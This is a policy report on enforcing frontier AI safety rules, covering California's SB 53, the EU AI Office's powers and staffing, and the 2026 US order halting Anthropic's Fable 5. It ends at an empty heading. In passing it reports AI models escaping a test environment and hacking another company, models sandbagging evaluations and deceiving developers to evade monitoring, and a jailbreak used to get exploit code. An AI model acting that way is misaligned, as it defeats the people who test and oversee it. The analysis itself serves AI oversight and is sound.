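# Can thinly staffed regulators or third-party auditors enforce AI safety rules?

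## What has to happen before an AI safety rule is enforced?

Enforcing an AI safety rule means making sure that a company building highly capable AI does what the law, or its own published promise, requires. These companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Until recently, they wrote most of the safety rules specific to their work themselves, in their safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out how a developer measures severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control, and what the developer will do at each level of risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had one in May 2025. Governments have since started turning these promises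 into legal duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets out those duties in detail. It is in force and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) from theft. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death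 or serious injury.

That last duty generally applies only to incidents that involve a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, from September 2026. The statute also covers cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Illinois and New York have similar laws, though New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires model evaluation and risk assessment for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce those provisions (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

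### Four steps, and one skipped test

Four things have to happen before a duty of this kind changes what a developer does. Someone has to examine the developer, the examination has to find the fault, whoever found it has to report it truthfully, and someone with authority has to act on the report.

A hypothetical developer, Tarn, promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release. In the test, volunteers with no weapons training plan a series of laboratory tasks with the model's help, and Tarn holds the model back if they do much better than a group working without it. When the test is running three weeks late and a competitor has just announced a launch, Tarn's managers release the model without the test. The company then states in its published report that it followed its framework. Tarn has probably violated SB 53 twice, first by breaking its framework and then by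 making the false statement.

Quite possibly nobody ever checks whether the test was run. SB 53 itself contains no inspection power. The Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries that Tarn writes, and outsiders cannot tell a release that was tested from one that was not. Homewood and colleagues note that even a company's directors, and employees on other projects, may be unable to tell whether it is following its framework. The law partly remedies this by forbidding retaliation against staff responsible for managing these risks if they take a well-founded concern to the Attorney General. The state may then hear about the skipped test, but only if one of a fairly small number of people decides to speak.

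Even if an examiner comes, she can miss the omission. If she works with the finished model through the interface that customers use, she can measure what the model does but can't see which tests Tarn ran. If Tarn gives her documents, she may mistake the previous model's test results for the current model's. To catch the omission, she needs dated logs, conversations with staff, and enough experience with such tests to notice that one is missing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, with more access for audits meant to give more assurance.

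Or she sees the gap but describes it gently, because Tarn pays her firm and will decide whether to hire it again. Her report says that the testing programme "continues to mature". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. A government inspector who hopes to work at Tarn one day has much the same reason to be gentle.

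Finally, an accurate report can reach someone who does nothing with it or who can do very little. Tarn's board may file it away without acting on it. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act does not provide for an order to run the missing test or take the model off the market.

Other laws can fill some of that gap, but slowly. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Four months later, on November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the claims as consumer protection and public nuisance. Bonta is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. Such an order could go well beyond a fine, but the state has to win it first.

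Each step depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, but suppose for illustration that each of the four steps has a 0.8 chance of succeeding if the earlier ones did. The chance that all four succeed is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, so Tarn would probably avoid enforcement. If examination were certain and nothing else changed, the chance would rise only to 0.51. If nobody ever acted on a report, it would be zero, however good the examiners were.

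### The powers and the people

An **inspection power** is a regulator's legal power to demand documents, test a model or enter premises. An **access right** is an outside auditor's legal or contractual right to see models, records and staff. Both can cover the same records, but if the developer refuses access, a regulator can usually fine it, while an auditor relying only on a contract can claim a breach or resign, and will probably lose the client either way.

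Acting on a finding takes other tools. A **stop order** is a binding government order to halt the training, use or sale of a model, like a stop-work order on a building site. A **remediation right** is a right to have the developer correct a fault by a deadline, with a consequence for missing it. Tarn, for example, could have to run the test within two weeks or withdraw the model until it has. Most faults call for something like a remediation right, because a stop order can cut off every customer at once, and a regulator with no milder tool may well take no action over a single skipped test.

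The US government has already issued something like a stop order to an AI company, but it used export-control powers rather than an AI safety statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model. Anthropic responded by disabling access to the most powerful version, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

Shutdown powers written specifically for AI are still proposals. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom released expert recommendations on November 18 that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California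 Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, and that legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

People call almost any outsider who examines a model an "auditor", which obscures a difference in what these outsiders can find. An **evaluator** tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An **auditor** checks a company's practices and claims against a standard, and may also test models. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim.) An evaluator could run Tarn's biology test herself and find the model harmless without learning that Tarn had never run the test. An auditor who asked for the test log would discover that Tarn had never run it, but might not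 know whether the model was dangerous.

### Two ways to divide the work

One of the two arrangements governments have been drifting towards is a regulator with strong legal powers but few people able to use them on a frontier model. The EU's AI Office is the leading example, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as significantly under-resourced for its mandate. Such an office can act on a finding, but it has trouble examining enough developers closely enough to produce findings.

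The other arrangement relies on private auditors, who may have the technical staff and the access but cannot order anyone to do anything. California moved towards this arrangement in 2026 with two laws signed by Governor Newsom. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess the safety of AI models under a government licence. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. CalMatters reports that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

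California has twice decided against such an obligation. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers. A later draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final Act does not require these audits. The November recommendations would reintroduce compulsory audits.

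The case for private auditors is mostly about capacity. Brundage and colleagues argue that a market of auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and agility, and would stop companies from grading their own work. They do not offer auditing as a substitute for regulation. They say it needs meaningful standards and strong incentives for companies to meet them, and an auditor cannot supply either on its own.

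Different bodies can also handle different steps. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for picking those models and decides which ones meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision.

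### What would make enforcement credible

Enforcement is credible if a developer that would gain from breaking a rule has enough reason to expect to be caught and face consequences. Tarn stood to gain three weeks on a competitor by skipping the test. Its managers would run the test out of self-interest alone only if they believed that someone would probably find out if they didn't, and that the consequences would outweigh the three weeks gained. How likely detection must be, and how severe the consequences, are questions for deterrence theory, but SB 53's cap on penalties gives a sense of scale. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the law's heaviest duties, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours of sales.

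Developers that would behave well anyway show little about whether enforcement is credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will commit to third-party monitoring, which may do a lot of good. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, and it has most reason to do so when the commitment is most burdensome.

Even a credible threat deters only people who know they are breaking a rule. If Tarn's engineers had run the test with a faulty script and believed the results, no threatened penalty would have changed what they did, and someone competent would have had to check the script to find the error.

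### Compliance, adequacy and safety

If an examiner gave Tarn a clean report, it could mean that Tarn follows its framework (compliance), that the framework is good enough for the risks (adequacy), or that the model is safe. Homewood and colleagues separate reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy. A developer can pass the first and fail the second by keeping every promise in a weak framework. Tarn broke a sensible promise, but the model it released may still be harmless.

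SB 53 is mainly a compliance law. It lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for the tests, which gives developers an incentive to promise less. Tarn could have removed the biology test from its framework before the launch and published the change with a justification within 30 days. Skipping the test would then not have violated the framework, as long as the revised version still covered the required topics. To address this, the November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, which auditors could use to assess frameworks.

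Faithfully following an adequate framework does not prove that a model is safe, because tests only sample a model's behaviour and can miss things. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable models will be more likely to perform strategically below their real ability, which would make a reassuring score weaker evidence of safety. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state has to compare the company's statements with its conduct to prove that it misled people, and needs evidence about the models and the environment in which the company tested them to show danger.

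The questions also require different staff. Much of a compliance review consists of checking records and conducting interviews, and Homewood and colleagues think a large accounting firm could carry out a minimal one, joined by an evaluation firm for anything more ambitious. Judging adequacy requires people who understand the threats, while judging the model requires people who can design tests for it and interpret the results. People who can do this testing are scarce outside government too. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own small unit.

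## What may the EU's AI Office do, and with how many people?

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a frontier developer, examine its models, have a model withdrawn from the market and prepare fines that could reach billions of euros for the largest companies. Only about 40 of its staff work on the most capable models. Its powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act, all now in force. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

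### Documents and model access

Under Article 91, the Commission may send a developer a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. It can ask for the technical documentation that developers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* does not require suspicion, so the Office can write to a developer that has done nothing unusual. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The scientific panel, made up of outside experts who advise the Office, can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

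This power would be the greatest threat to Tarn, the hypothetical developer that skipped its biology test. The Office could ask for the dated log of the test. Tarn would then have to admit that no log exists, refuse to answer, or send an earlier model's results and hope that nobody noticed. Refusing to answer and misleading the Office are both punishable in themselves. But the Office needs staff who know to ask for the log and who closely read what Tarn sends.

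According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may examine the model itself to check compliance when the documents it obtained under Article 91 are insufficient. It may also examine the model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after the scientific panel has sent a formal warning called a qualified alert. In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

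The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a developer could otherwise watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

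A developer has limited room to resist at this stage. The Commission must give reasons for its request and specify the access it wants. If it appoints outside experts to run the evaluation, the developer can object in writing that they lack independence or expertise, but the Commission decides whether to keep them. A developer that withholds access risks a fine.

### Corrective measures and withdrawal

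Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request can face a fine.

The conditions in the European Commission's *Article 93* are awkward for a small office. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The separate provision on ordinary compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for the most advanced models. On a literal reading, the Commission can therefore tell a developer to write a missing copyright policy based on documents alone, but must evaluate the model before telling the developer to repair its safety work. It could skip the evaluation and go straight to withdrawal, which the article requires only to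 be "necessary and appropriate". However, withdrawing a model over one missing test would be hard to defend under that standard.

Negotiation may often be easier. During a "structured dialogue" under the Act, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen it. This procedure is the closest thing in the Act to a remediation right for safety faults. Lawfare compares it to EU competition law, under which companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

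The implementing regulation adds a power much closer to a stop order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a violation at first sight.

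The power to impose an interim ban may not survive a legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and the implementing regulation rests on provisions that let the Commission lay down "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer facing a ban could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators never granted. Withdrawal, recall and the interim ban also concern only the market, and none of these provisions expressly mentions halting training or use inside the company. Models can do harm during internal use too, as OpenAI's did in July when they hacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

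### Fines and the right to contest them

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days of sales. For a company with a turnover of roughly €500 million, the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53 is less than one day of sales. Lawfare estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

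Lawfare also gives a lower ceiling, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that fail to answer information requests or refuse access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* has no such tier and applies the same 3% ceiling to four kinds of conduct: breaking the Act's substantive rules, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a requested measure, and denying access for an evaluation. The 1% figure appears in the Act's general penalties for incorrect information, and Lawfare may have taken it from there. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a vendor's compliance guide, lists those penalties separately from the fines for model developers.

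The error matters because a lower ceiling for hiding a violation would give companies a reason not to answer. If hiding a violation could cost Tarn at most 1% of turnover and confirming it could cost 3%, Tarn's lawyers might reasonably advise it to stay silent, but a single ceiling would remove that reason.

To fine a developer, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file under a confidentiality agreement. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to a recital of the Act reproduced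 by Springlex (2024), where the Act's own safeguards fall short, model developers have the same procedural rights as other companies under the EU's product-surveillance rules.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step, even an invitation to a dialogue, restarts this period. The outer limit is normally ten years. A small office can therefore return to a case when it has the people, although a fine in 2031 would do little about a dangerous model released in 2026.

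Developers may also be able to wait out a demand for access. Article 101 covers how to calculate a "periodic penalty payment", which grows until the company complies, but does not specify when the Commission may impose one on a model developer.

### Can officials enter a developer's offices?

The AI Office's officials can inspect a company's premises for some AI systems, but Articles 91 to 93 give them no such power for models. The Act distinguishes a model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, from a system built on it, such as ChatGPT. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave the Office wide inspection powers over certain systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. If a company obstructs them, national authorities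 must help, with police if necessary. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the draft powers to those in competition law, where surprise visits are common.

These inspections cover systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets the Office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that refuse an inspection, and recover its costs when it finds a violation. The articles on models give it neither power.

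An inspection of ChatGPT could still turn up evidence about the model beneath it. Article 75a limits the use of what inspectors find to "the purpose of this Regulation", which covers the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. But the Office has to tell the company what the inspection is about, and a company would surely object if an inspection about chatbot labels turned into a search for biology test logs. Officials also cannot enter premises outside the EU, and most frontier developers train their models and keep their senior researchers in the United States or China. If Tarn were based in San Francisco, the information request would remain the main threat to it.

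### How many people does the Office have?

Published counts of the AI Office's staff range from about 30 to about 165, largely because they cover different groups and dates. The earliest is in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), a complaint by a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives a figure for autumn 2025. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports the answer that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave to a parliamentary question about staffing in June 2026. Two later press articles also give figures: *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish outlet Dagens PS.

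| Date | Whole office | Smaller group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | not given | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 in the AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | not given | 36 in the evaluation unit | Stan |
| August 2026 | about 145 | about 35 supervising the most powerful models | Dagens PS |

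The larger numbers include many people who don't enforce anything. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". The three smaller figures for 2026 probably describe much the same group. Virkkunen gave the size of a whole unit, while Dagens PS used AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate of how many people supervise the most powerful models. Around 40 is a reasonable working estimate. Virkkunen said most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

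The Office as a whole has grown by about 70% since December 2024. The safety unit's growth is harder to work out, because Voss's figure of 30 included everyone working on the Act.

Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, reports that the Office is recruiting about 40 contract staff, which would bring the total to about 165. The article appears to be machine-written, so it needs some caution, and its total seems to add the new posts to the older count of 125. Adding them to the 145 in Dagens PS would give about 185. A companion piece, *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026), gives the application deadline as 8 September, five weeks after enforcement began. The posts include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so fewer than 40 of the recruits will be able to test a model.

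The Office's work has grown too. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 more staff to handle the extra work of centralising enforcement and running a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Some or all of the 40 contract posts may belong to that plan. The Digital Omnibus says that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but it gives no number and leaves the EU's normal budget procedure unchanged.

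### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found the Office advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars. EU pay scales leave the Office little room to offer a particular candidate more. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

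Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Office can hire only EU citizens, and an unwritten expectation that staff come from across the member states narrows the choice further. At least two employees left in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute, which can pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

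Senior posts have stayed empty for long periods. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to the post.

Still, the Office has hired some strong people. Its safety unit recruited Jan Brauner, an AI researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, along with specialists from Google and the UK institute. So some experts will accept the lower pay, perhaps because few other jobs offer any legal power over frontier developers. But the Office seems to lack a way to hire many of them quickly.

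### How many would be enough?

The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the number in the current safety unit. This figure is separate from the total of about 160 staff that the whole Office expected to reach by the end of 2025. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain made the recommendation after judging the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but gives no calculation behind the number.

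Other estimates are similar. Touzet thinks the work will probably need more than 150 people. Voss wanted over 200 in the two units responsible for safety and compliance by the end of 2025. He based this partly on a comparison with the team enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 staff by the same date.

None of these numbers comes with a published account of how many hours it takes to evaluate a model or bring a case, so they are better read as informed judgements than as measurements. But all of them imply that the present team is several times too small. Even if each were too high by half, the Office would need roughly twice as many people as it now has working on frontier models.

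### Borrowed expertise

The scientific panel adds 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. Besides sending alerts, its members can carry out evaluations, and the Commission can appoint them without an open call. For other experts, the Commission can draw up a standing list or buy services through public procurement. It has already invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one part on testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

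Finding experts who know frontier models but have no ties to their developers will be difficult. The Commission must judge an expert's independence by considering their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, not only with the company under examination. Having worked for a developer doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but the rule puts the eligibility of many of the most experienced evaluators in doubt. A strict reading would protect the Office from bias but leave it fewer experts to choose from.

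Hired evaluators also leave much of the work to the Office's own staff. They must still decide which model to examine, specify the evaluators' access, supervise the contractor, judge whether the results amount to a violation and write a decision that will hold up in court. If an outside team found that Tarn's model gives real help with weapons, a handful of officials would still have to turn that finding into a binding measure.

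The Office can also learn about faults from people who report them. It has a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which in Tarn's case might do more good than another ten evaluators. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use a separate channel, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice when a model's documentation is wrong, but they're unlikely to know which tests its developer skipped.

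### What the Office has done since August 2026

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient. Dialogue suits a small office, and developers may be franker when they aren't preparing for litigation. But outsiders can't easily tell whether these conversations change anything.

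The Office still began using its formal powers fairly soon, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Borak describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act and notes that they followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nair says the requests covered safety and security as well as copyright and transparency.

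Writing to so many companies at once looks more like routine supervision than a response to one scandal. Lawfare had suggested in May that the Office start this way, by asking every signatory of the Code of Practice to show how it was keeping its commitments. The Code is voluntary and explains how to meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. A broad round of requests gives the Office a baseline but leaves its small staff with more than 30 sets of answers to check.

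Mätzler reports that the Office titled the requests "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies must answer them. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although it can be fined for answering falsely. Under Article 91, which has no such voluntary category, developers "shall supply" the information. Virkkunen had also told Parliament that answering would become mandatory in August. A company that ignored the request could argue from the title that it was free to do so, but the text of Article 91 favours the Commission.

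There is no clear record of any later formal step against a model developer up to early December. Nair reports no fines by 3 September. In the three months after that, the Commission may have started an evaluation or requested a measure without saying so, because Articles 92 and 93 do not require it to announce either. The August requests show that the Office can ask questions, but there is no public evidence yet of what it does with the answers.

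On 2 December the AI Act's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images took effect. The same day, the Commission sent information requests about such apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the DSA rather than the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Is a slow start a bad sign?

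Supporters of the Office can reply that early enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) also began with information requests. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Lawfare notes that none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, yet platforms began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. Given that record, the Office's four months without fining an AI developer is little evidence that its enforcement is weak.

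The comparison is less reassuring about the AI Office's next steps, because the DSA team had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. It could also see more of what it regulated. Users and researchers can observe much of what happens on a social network, but a skipped safety test leaves almost no trace outside the company. The AI Office therefore depends more on the answers it receives and on staff who can tell when an answer is wrong. If it hasn't moved from requests to an evaluation or formal proceedings by late 2027, the comparison with the DSA will no longer do much to justify the delay.

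Besides staff numbers, pressure from Washington could limit enforcement. Dagens PS reports that the Trump administration has repeatedly reacted angrily when EU digital rules affect American companies, most recently over fines against Google in July 2026. McNamara warned that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. He was describing a risk, not a case that the Commission had dropped. The Commission, which also negotiates trade for the EU, would have to approve any large fine on an American developer, however good the Office's evidence.

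People in Europe disagree about which risks the few available staff should work on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, has urged the Commission to enforce the rules across the full range of risks, and not to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. But about 40 people work on the most capable models, and moving any of them to copyright or manipulation would leave fewer to check whether developers ran their safety tests.

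## What happens when stopping power and technical staff sit in different offices?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within five hours, and the government's own model testers seem to have had little say in the decision. The testers work in a small centre inside the Commerce Department, which holds the stopping power, and the centre's advice is not binding. The EU's AI Office has both testers and legal powers, but too few people to make much use of them.

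### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work.

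At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, got his first error at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Mondaq reports a 90-minute deadline, so either Anthropic missed it or the 90 minutes began after the directive arrived.

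The directive cited national security without specifying the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company gathered that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The concern came from a report by Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

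Anthropic complied and objected the same evening. It said it had received only verbal evidence. It also said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. It argued that if officials held every company to the standard of recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow fault, nearly all new releases would stop. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

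Anthropic later tested the claim about other models and found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order denied attackers almost nothing, because they could have used another model. But Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government hasn't published evidence for or against it.

### How the restriction ended

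On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were about 100 of them. The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

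By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious use. Commerce kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

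The settlement worked much like a remediation right. Someone reported a fault, the developer fixed it, government researchers tested the fix, and the developer still faced a penalty if the problem recurred. But the two sides negotiated the terms while the product was offline, and there was no published standard for how good the fix had to be. Other developers couldn't tell from the case which jailbreaks would lead to a ban.

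### What the government's testers did

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the main US government office for testing frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

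None of this seems to have affected the decision much. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This suggests that the government's testers were less alarmed than the officials behind the order, though it doesn't prove that the order was a mistake, because strong safeguards can still have a serious hole. CAISI can't easily confirm or correct Anthropic's account, because that same month the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

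The lack of published reasons also leaves room for a political explanation. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about using AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On the night of the order, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) raised the possibility that it was retribution for that dispute. Two weeks later, officials also intervened in the release of an OpenAI model, which makes a grudge against Anthropic less likely to be the whole explanation. But they gave Anthropic an order and only made a request of OpenAI, possibly because Anthropic's model was already public.

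Acting on a finding, the last of the four steps of enforcement, took a few hours in this case. Amazon supplied the finding, and no rule required anyone in government to repeat its test before acting. A government can evidently halt a model without a staff of inspectors if the developer obeys. But without competent testers whose conclusions affect the decision, it may halt a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running, and outsiders can't tell whether it has made either mistake.

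Export controls were also an odd way to deal with a jailbreak. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, calls the directive an escalation in the use of these controls. On its face, the directive left every American free to use the jailbreak, and it led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The firm advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that can sort users this way. A developer with such controls could comply with the same order by cutting off only foreigners, which would do little about the danger from American users.

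### The request to OpenAI

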